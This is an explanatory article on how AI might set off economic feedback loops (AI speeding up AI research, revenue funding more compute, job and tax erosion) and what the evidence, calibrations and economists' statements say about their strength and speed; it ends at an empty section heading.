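# AI, economic feedback loops and the social contract: the claims and the evidence

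## What the claims say and the terms they use

An economic feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. For example, interest left in a savings account earns more interest. Some economists, artificial intelligence (AI) developers and critics of the AI industry argue that AI will set off several such loops at once, or strengthen existing ones. AI systems would help build better AI systems, the income from them would pay for more machines, and people who lost their jobs would spend less, so other people would lose theirs too. In the more far-reaching versions of the argument, these loops change how people earn a living, how states raise money, and what governments and citizens owe each other, perhaps within years.

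The argument has three links:

1. AI strengthens an economic feedback loop.
2. The loop shifts income and bargaining power, mostly from people who live by their work to people who own machines and software.
3. Institutions such as tax systems, welfare states and labour law then change, and quickly.

Each link needs its own evidence, because each can fail while the one before it holds. AI might speed up growth while new kinds of work keep wages rising at the same pace. Or wages might lag behind growth for thirty years while the tax code stays roughly as it was. The whole claim is also less likely than any single link. Someone who gives the first link a 70 percent chance, and each later link 70 percent if the one before it holds, should give the whole claim only about 34 percent.

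### How large a loop's effect becomes

A reinforcing loop enlarges a change, and a balancing loop shrinks it. Suppose a bus line loses passengers to a new cycle path. In the reinforcing loop, the operator earns less and cuts some services, the longer waits drive off more passengers, and the operator cuts again. At the same time, in the balancing loop, the emptier buses offer more seats and keep better time, which wins a few passengers back.

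Whether the line survives depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a one percent change in another. Suppose the operator cuts services by 0.8 percent for each one percent of passengers lost, and each one percent cut in services drives away 0.5 percent of passengers. The product of these elasticities, 0.4, is the loop gain, which is the size of each round of the loop's effect relative to the round before. If the cycle path takes 100 passengers, the first service cut loses the line another 40, the next 16, and the next about 6. The total loss settles near 167, which leaves the line worse off but still running. Because the gain is a product, a small enough elasticity at any one step keeps it low. If a contract fixes the operator's timetable, the elasticity at that step is zero, and the first loss of passengers causes no further losses.

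If the gain *g* is constant and between zero and one, an initial push of size 1 grows to a total of 1/(1 − *g*). In the table, the first round is the push itself.

| Loop gain | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | no limit |

Most feedback loops amplify a change and then level off rather than run away. Even when a loop's gain starts above one, it tends to fall below one as the loop uses up whatever drives it. The bus line, for example, is eventually left with only passengers who own neither a car nor a bicycle. To determine whether a change will run away, someone therefore has to estimate the gain, as well as show that a loop exists and is reinforcing.

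It is hard to tell early on whether a loop's gain is above or below one. After three rounds, a loop with a gain of 0.9 looks almost the same as one with a gain of 1.1, though the first will level off at ten times the initial change while the second will keep growing. A loop with a gain of 0.9 also needs 22 rounds to get nine-tenths of the way to its final size. If each round takes a year, as it would for a government budget, that is 22 years. A claim about change "within years" therefore depends on short rounds as well as a high gain.

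Balancing loops fit the same formula with a negative gain. If a reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.9 and a balancing loop with a gain of −0.5 act on the same quantity at the same pace, the net gain is 0.4, and an initial push grows to about 1.7 times its original size instead of ten times. Removing the balancing loop makes the effect six times as large, even though the reinforcing loop is unchanged.

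### Income, bargaining power and the social contract

The second link is usually measured by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital. The labour share falls with displacement, the loss of tasks from people to machines, and rises with reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people. If machines take over bookkeeping and the same firms begin to hire data analysts, both are happening, and the net effect on the labour share depends on which is larger.

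Total wages can rise even as the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls. If national income grows from 100 to 150 while the labour share drops from 60 to 50 percent, total wages rise from 60 to 75. People who disagree about AI's effects on labour are sometimes talking about different measures, with some referring to total wages and others to the labour share.

The third link concerns the social contract. Philosophers such as Hobbes and Rousseau used the idea of a contract to explain why anyone should obey a state. In the debate over AI, the term means the practical arrangement in which people supply work, taxes and consent, and receive income, protection and a say in government. The worry is that if machines do the work and their owners pay the taxes, most people will have less that they can withhold from employers and governments, and so less power to bargain.

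### The July 2026 statement

Economists of very different politics have signed a cautious version of the claim. On 13 July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, released a short text called "We Must Act Now". The accompanying announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later there were nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

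The text is four sentences long, as the Associated Press noted in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (ABC News, 2026). The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

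Every forecast in the text is hedged with "may" or "could". Human Resources Director (2026), in *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, pointed out that the signatories name no occupations or sectors and propose no laws. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reads the text as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. The signatories do not mention feedback loops. Of the three links, they treat the second as a risk and the third as a task to work on now. The number of signatories is good evidence that economists take the possibility seriously, but it provides little evidence about any particular mechanism.

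Some of the organisers go further in their own statements. Korinek said in the announcement that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have "only a few years" to adapt to AI. Cunningham said "We are driving in the fog" and was less sure of the direction.

The signatories include Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, as well as Jason Furman, Gita Gopinath and Gina Raimondo, who have all worked in economic policy. Some signatories have a stake in the matter, including OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Korinek is also at Anthropic, on leave from his university. A warning that AI may soon be radically powerful can be welcome publicity for companies that sell it, though these companies would also be subject to the guardrails.

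The sharpest objection, from John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was more to the call to act than to the forecast. Policymakers, he wrote, would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed those who had steered nuclear power for destroying it. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who signed, replied in effect that somebody is already steering AI. In his view, the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work, is "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", so leaving it alone is also a choice of direction. They disagree partly about whether a government does more harm by acting early on bad information or late on good information. The answer depends heavily on how fast the change comes.

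### Loops that disable one another

*Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* (2025), a working paper by Jaffar Humayoon, makes the strongest form of the claim found in this debate. Humayoon posted a summary on Futurium, a European Commission platform that accepts outside contributions. The summary is not a Commission position. He describes nine loops. In one, firms automate, wage income falls, customers spend less, and firms under pressure automate further. In another, tax revenue falls with wages, governments lose doctors, teachers and civil servants, services get worse, and voters lose the trust that reform would require.

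Humayoon's central claim is that each loop, as it grows, uses up the resource that would have corrected the others, and his case does not depend on the strength of any one loop. A government would normally respond to a fall in spending with borrowing and benefits, but the shrinking tax base has weakened its finances. It would normally rely on a capable civil service to handle a credit crunch, but it has been cutting that service. He argues that the remedies face the same problem, because a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), a tax on robots and a public jobs programme all depend on taxable income, which the loops reduce. He concludes that governments must set the money aside while their finances are still sound, for instance in a sovereign wealth fund.

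In terms of loop gain, this argument is about the balancing loops. A set of reinforcing loops that looked harmless at a net gain of 0.4 could become dangerous if the balancing loops weakened, even if no reinforcing loop got stronger. Economists have good reason to take that seriously, since estimates of gain from calm years would miss the weakening.

Humayoon does not estimate any gain. He lists measurable indicators, such as the wage share and household debt relative to income, but gives only the direction in which he expects them to move. He says he is mapping conditions, not predicting that they will occur. His scenario requires several loops to take effect in the same short period, and it gives little weight to opposing forces, such as falling prices or spending by the people who own the machines. In a comment under the post, Remy Wehrung argued that much of Europe's weakness, especially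 its reliance on taxing labour, predates AI. Humayoon largely agreed and added that the loops would unfold differently in countries with more varied sources of revenue.

### The case for slow diffusion

Humayoon's argument depends on firms adopting AI over quarters or years while institutions take years or decades to adapt. Many economists and computer scientists doubt that firms will adopt AI that quickly. Acemoglu is one of them, although he signed the July statement. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported in October 2026 that he still expects AI to take over about 5 percent of what people do at work within ten years and to raise GDP by about 1.5 percent. He starts with the simple office and cognitive tasks that AI could automate by the end of the 2020s, which make up about 20 percent of work in the US economy. Based on how electricity and computers spread, he assumes that firms will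 automate a quarter of that work within a decade. His main comparison is electricity. Central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. He calls the estimate rough and concedes that the models have improved faster than he expected. If firms automated half of that work instead of a quarter, his 5 percent estimate would rise to 10 percent.

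*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the fullest statement of the slow view. By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products each have their own speed limit. Even if a laboratory releases a better model overnight, a hospital still has to find out where the model is reliable, retrain its staff, settle who is liable for errors and perhaps wait for a regulator.

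Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), predicts slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment at great cost, and better software alone has not fixed that. Data on use could therefore refute their view in a way that a record benchmark score could not. They distinguish releasing a capability from people using it ("deployment is not diffusion"), and report that nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but that the share of working hours in which they used it was between 0.5 and 3.5 percent.

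In *After the ChatGPT Moment*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the record. It finds that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the next 100 million took most of a year, and that two months is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. The two sides are largely measuring different things. Epoch's figure measures how many people try AI, but the feedback loops depend much more on how much paid work AI does. The early evidence on paid work favoured the slow view, but it dates from 2024 and 2025, before AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own came into wide use.

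Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the development most likely to prove them wrong is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some such break occurs, and argued that even then no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The slow view thus mainly challenges the speed that the claim requires and leaves open how far the loops would eventually go.

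### Five loops

The claim breaks down into five loops, each of which helps to start the next:

1. AI systems take over part of the research that produces better AI systems, a process that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes from its own work in *When AI builds itself* (2026).
2. Better AI earns more for its owners, who spend part of the money on more chips, data centres and robots.
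3. Firms that replace staff with these machines take away one another's customers, and weaker sales give them a reason to lay off more people.
4. As wages shrink, so does the revenue of states that mainly tax wages, and governments that are short of money cut staff and services or automate them, which lowers wage income again.
5. A state that comes to live on income from AI depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and citizens who have lost that leverage find it harder to stop the state from moving further in the same direction.

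## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies improve their models partly by finding better algorithms for training and running them. A better algorithm produces a more capable model from the same computing power, or compute. The more capable model helps the company's researchers find the next improvement sooner by writing code, running experiments and proposing ideas. That improvement goes into the next model, and the loop repeats.

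AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. People use the term recursive self-improvement for everything from a model fixing a programmer's bug to a model designing its successor unaided. The disagreement is about how strong the feedback loop is, and whether it could keep speeding up progress even if a company stopped adding researchers and chips.

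### The condition for acceleration

Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of the July statement, and eight co-authors worked out what that would take in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to train a model to a given level of performance. Because of better algorithms, training a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 takes about 1/700 of the compute it took in 2019.

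Past progress affects new progress by two routes. Directly, earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find, and usually harder, because researchers pick the easy ideas first. Indirectly, greater efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models help to make the next discoveries. Each effect is an elasticity. If a company's staff and compute stay fixed, progress speeds up on its own when:

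*direct effect* + (*effect of efficiency on capability* × *effect of capability on new discoveries*) > 1

In a hypothetical example, a 1 percent increase in accumulated progress directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.5 percent. It also raises AI capability by 0.8 percent, and each percent of capability raises the pace by another 0.5 percent. The total effect is 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.9 percent, just below the 1 percent needed to sustain growth without adding research effort. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that each percent of capability raises the pace by 0.7 percent, the total is 1.06 percent and passes that threshold. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1 percent, so firms have to keep adding research effort just to maintain their rate of growth.

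Below one, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The bus line's losses, by contrast, stopped. At one, each doubling takes the same time, and above one, each takes less time than the one before. The table is based on an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

| Total effect | Regime | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | fading | 28 months | 78 months |
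| 1.0 | steady | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.3 | accelerating | 5 months | under 2 months |

The effects can also change over time. If software already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which the total of these effects rises above one while AI makes the improvements it is suited to, then drops when the remaining work does not suit it.

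### Fifteen percent and nine percent

The economists put numbers on this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so one percent more effort goes with about one percent more efficiency. They also estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, since that gives about 15 percent more efficiency, which adds about one more point.

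They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to a compound gain of about 9 percent per point.

Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop gain of 0.6. If staff and compute keep growing at a steady rate and the elasticities hold, this gain would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as without AI's help, and progress would then stay at that pace. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

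The inputs are weak. Employees estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If the true gain were 1.5-fold, the 9 percent would fall to about 2.5 percent. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

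In February, METR (2026) said the data from its newest trial of how much AI speeds up developers were unreliable, mainly because more developers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too small.

Companies also do not publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and the economists found no data on spending for those AI systems. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, research effort is now growing faster than the calibration assumes, and each percent of that growth yields less. The calibration could also be wrong in the other direction, because recent estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure, the threshold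 drops to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate exceeds it. The calibration is more useful for showing what companies would have to disclose than for judging whether they have passed the threshold.

### When AI does all the research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, define such an explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. They think better software could cause one without new chips.

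Fully automating AI research would remove one limit on it, the supply of human researchers. The same chips can run more copies of a more efficient model, so the research workforce would grow as models became more efficient. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's.

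But a workforce that grows by itself can still fail to keep up as the work gets harder. Suppose the workforce doubles each time efficiency doubles, but each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes one and a half times as long as the one before, so progress slows even with no humans involved. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, which compare the gain from extra researchers with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if these returns are above one and slows if they are below one.

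Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill's study of historical data, which gives central estimates ranging from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At the average of these estimates, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as today's after about a year and a half.

These estimates are uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent interval reaches below one, to 0.73 and 0.38. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers from the names on published papers, which may miss people in neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the added compute, in which case the true returns would be lower. But most such estimates leave out improvements that developers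 make to a model after its main training, which could make the estimates too low.

Even with returns above one, other frictions could hold the loop back:

- **Compute.** Researchers test ideas by running experiments. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible. Chan and colleagues call it unclear whether they must.
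- **Data.** The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer checks. In biology, a model may have to wait for a laboratory.
- **Hard-to-automate tasks.** A few tasks that AI does badly could set the pace for everything else. One theoretical model suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research would overcome this, but nobody has measured which tasks will resist or how much they matter.
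- **Training time.** The largest training runs can last three months or more, although developers can improve a finished model without starting again.

When the total effect is above one, the simplest models predict infinite capability by a fixed date, because they treat progress as continuous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that this cannot happen if each round of the loop takes at least some minimum time, since only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. To reach infinity, the rounds have to keep getting shorter, say from two years to one year to six months, so that infinitely many fit into four years. If rounds have a minimum length, growth can still speed up for as long as the loop holds, and Ord regards that as the more likely form of an explosion.

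The returns of 1.2 to 1.9 apply to full automation, while the 9 percent that falls short of 15 applies to today's partial automation. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return to research by the response of research effort to capability and the response of capability to efficiency. With today's partial automation, the last two multiply to about 0.6. Chan and colleagues assume that under full automation one percent more efficiency brings one percent more research labour, so those two multiply to one and only the return to research remains. Chan and colleagues cite the September calibration and agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, although they expect newer systems to be close to it.

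The two papers differ substantively only on the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about one and Chan and colleagues at 1.2 to 1.9. At exactly one, even full automation would give only steady growth. The estimates are not quite comparable, because Chan and colleagues count only labour while Cunningham and colleagues also count compute, but a lot of the disagreement about an explosion depends on this number.

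### What Anthropic's records show

Anthropic has published the most detailed measures of automation. It reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development, working with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, according to its September post. The figure measures the share of work Claude led, not how much faster research went. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

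Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold tied more directly to the speed of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as the plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR (2026) had already criticized the evidence in the company's February risk report, noting that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation.

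Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks, and METR's findings, published on 5 November, raised the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's overall estimate was that the speed of progress had about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR added that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

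Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement and that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is clear only if one includes unreleased models.

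The benchmark scores are also open to doubt, because a company may tune its models to the tests it tracks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a related criticism of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. He rescaled its score to match the public index, with Claude's help, and said the jump then looked less impressive. His graph may contain errors, since at least one older model's score on it does not match the published one. But METR's 1.9 also uses Anthropic's internal index, so the same doubt applies to it.

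How much faster must researchers work for progress as a whole to double? Anthropic's estimate was a speed-up roughly ten times what it then observed, which would be about 40-fold. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put it at around fivefold in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, arrives at about tenfold:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must go two to three times as fast.
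2. Algorithms depend on experiments as well as on researchers. If the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence.

Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it set for itself. But the pace of research could double even if the loop cannot sustain its own acceleration. A steady gain of 0.5 is enough to double the pace in the long run, and Anthropic's compute also kept growing throughout the year. If the gain were above one, the pace would keep rising, to three times the old rate and then four, even with compute growing no faster than before. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the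 next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind several times during the assessment. As of November 2026, the loop has probably become strong enough to matter, but its gain is still unknown.

### Narrow and broad capability

METR's doubling applies to "well specified tasks", according to its report as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. These tasks matter most for the research loop but make up only part of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI systems improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability has to feed back for research to accelerate.

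AI research could accelerate sharply while most firms notice little. Suppose a model becomes very good at making training code run faster. An automatic test shows within minutes whether a change worked, so the model can try thousands. The same model may be hardly better at managing a building site or calming an angry customer, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success. Cunningham and colleagues think this uneven acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one, and they expect the quickest gains in software, games and mathematics.

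In the economists' equations, broad capability accelerates only if better algorithms keep carrying over to it. If each gain in efficiency adds less to what a model can do in an office or a hospital, say for lack of data from those places, the research loop can run above one while broad capability grows steadily or slows down. A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which the economists cite, already gives some reason to expect such a gap. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

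The gap could also close quickly. A system that searches only for better benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from a handful of examples, which would be as useful in a hospital as in a laboratory. Narrow capability can also raise an AI company's revenue long before it changes the wider economy, because software firms will pay for a model that programs better. The company can then spend the revenue on more compute.

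## AI income that pays for more machines

An AI company that sells a better model earns more money, and it can spend some of that money on chips and data to train an even better model, which it sells to more customers. Unlike the research loop, this one does not depend on AI making discoveries. A company could keep improving its models without better algorithms by spending each year's extra revenue on more chips.

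The loop can also run through a whole economy. If AI raises output in offices, factories and farms, national income goes up. People and firms save part of the increase, and some of those savings pay for data centres and robots, which raise output again. Cunningham and colleagues use the same equations for a firm and a country, with output meaning either the firm's revenue or the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces.

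A single firm has more room to grow than the industry as a whole. It can double its stock of chips without raising their price much, and it can win customers from its rivals. When every firm tries to do the same, chip makers need new factories, data centres need new power stations, and firms often gain customers only by taking them from each other.

### How strongly output must respond

The condition for the research loop held a company's compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues drop that restriction, following Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, who worked out a general rule for research sectors that feed one another. Progress speeds up on its own when three terms add up to more than one:

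*research loop* + (*output response* × *training response*) + (*output response* × *discovery response* × *carry-over*) > 1

The output response is the percentage by which output rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent. The training response is how much capability rises with 1 percent more training compute and data. The discovery response is how much faster algorithms improve with 1 percent more compute for experiments and for AI systems that do research. The carry-over converts those extra discoveries into capability, accounting for how much earlier discoveries make later ones harder or easier. If AI has no effect on output, the last two terms are zero and only the research loop remains.

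Here is an illustrative case. The research loop is 0.6, as in the September calibration, and the other values are invented: a training response of 0.8, a discovery response of 0.5 and a carry-over of 1. If *y* is the output response, the sum is 0.6 + 0.8*y* + 0.5*y*, and it passes one when *y* is above 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31. The required response changes a lot with the strength of the research loop:

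| Research loop | Output response needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 |

A research loop of 0.6 and a spending loop of 0.5 would each fade by themselves, but together they accelerate.

Capability has no natural unit, so 0.31 means little on its own. Multiplying it by the training response gives about 0.25, which means that each doubling of training compute and data would have to raise output by about 19 percent.

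Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on compute and data grows in proportion to output, but a company that puts a rising share of its revenue into chips, or borrows to buy them, can run the loop faster for a while. Their calibration also leaves out the spending terms, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop. Using the full condition would require estimates of five more elasticities.

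Davidson and colleagues simulated the combined loops using trends in AI progress. In their model, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. Ord's objection to infinite growth is stronger here than for software, because data centres, power lines and chip factories take years to build.

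Forethought, a research organisation, also considers the slower, physical loops more likely to sustain acceleration. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50 percent for software improvements alone, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. It supports these estimates with qualitative reasoning only.

### Doubling productivity in a fifth of the economy

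How much AI raises output depends on how easily the goods it makes cheaper can replace other goods. Suppose AI doubles productivity in a fifth of the economy and leaves the rest unchanged.

If people must use goods in fixed proportions, most of the gain goes unused. A house needs one set of plans however fast architects can draw, so half the architects would have to move to other work. Producing the old output now takes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of the old labour and machines, so using all of them raises output to 1/0.9 of its old level, a gain of about 11 percent.

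If people instead keep spending a fifth of their income on the cheaper goods, they buy more of them, and output rises by a factor of 2 to the power 0.2, or about 15 percent. If any good can replace any other and workers stay where they are, output rises to 0.8 + (0.2 × 2) = 1.2, a gain of 20 percent. If workers could all move into the more productive fifth, output would double.

These differences widen as productivity keeps rising:

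| Productivity in the affected fifth | Fixed proportions | Constant spending shares | Free substitution, workers stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +11% | +15% | +20% |
| 10 times | +22% | +58% | +180% |
| No limit | +25% | no limit | no limit |

*From AI boom to economic bust*, a sceptical column published in The Korea Times in October 2026, relies on this kind of calculation. Its author, who has a research group at Oxford, accepts that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20 percent of the US and British economies. He argues that total output would then rise by "only 20 percent", so forecasts of much faster growth are an illusion.

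His figure assumes free substitution, which is generous to AI. Legal advice can't easily replace a care home, so 11 to 15 percent fits his own assumptions better. Even an 11 percent gain is large. Spread over ten years, it would add about one percentage point a year to US growth of 2 percent, and a 20 percent gain would nearly double that rate. In both cases, growth would be far below the 10 to 15 percent that he quotes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

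The column also covers only one doubling, while the spending loop depends on how much each further doubling adds. With fixed proportions, a second doubling in the same fifth raises output by about 6 percent and a third doubling by 3 percent, so the loop weakens each time. With constant spending shares, every doubling adds 15 percent.

The size of the affected sector matters too. The author expects AI to do little for care, construction and hospitality. If robots brought the affected share to two fifths, one doubling would add 25 percent even with fixed proportions. He also describes a balancing loop that the arithmetic leaves out, in which data centres push up the price of electricity. This keeps inflation and interest rates high, which makes the next round of investment more expensive.

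### Growth with and without weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which machines replace people task by task. If output rises by 1 percent and people invest a constant share of it, the stock of machines eventually rises by 1 percent too. That raises output again, by 1 percent times the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, so this share is the loop gain. If technology alone raises output by 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent when the owners' share is a third, 2 percent when it is half, and 10 percent when it is nine tenths. As the share approaches 100 percent, growth rises without limit.

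History does not fit this simple version. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, yet US growth and capital's share of income were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues suggest that one reason is weak links in production, which are tasks that output depends on and that other tasks cannot easily replace. As machines make food and cars cheaper, people spend more of their income on work that machines cannot yet do.

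In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People do an ever smaller share of the work, but growth stays steady and they still earn about two thirds of national income, because their remaining tasks are both essential and expensive. The example requires that tasks be poor substitutes for one another and that some always remain for people. Essential tasks that still need people can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

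Charles Jones has since applied the idea to current AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Around half of past economic growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. At that rate, a machine that only matches a person today would be twice as productive as that person in about 24 years. Most of the gain from automating a task therefore comes after the machine takes it over, as the machine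 keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports the paper's estimate that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites the paper's fastest scenario, in which the growth rate itself reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. The estimates differ largely because they assume different speeds for automating the remaining tasks, and past data cannot show which assumption is right.

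Once machines can do all production, including building more machines, no weak links remain. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the research on this case, conclude that growth would then rise dramatically and the labour share would fall, even if AI did no research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger total income.

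### Wages when computers can do all essential work

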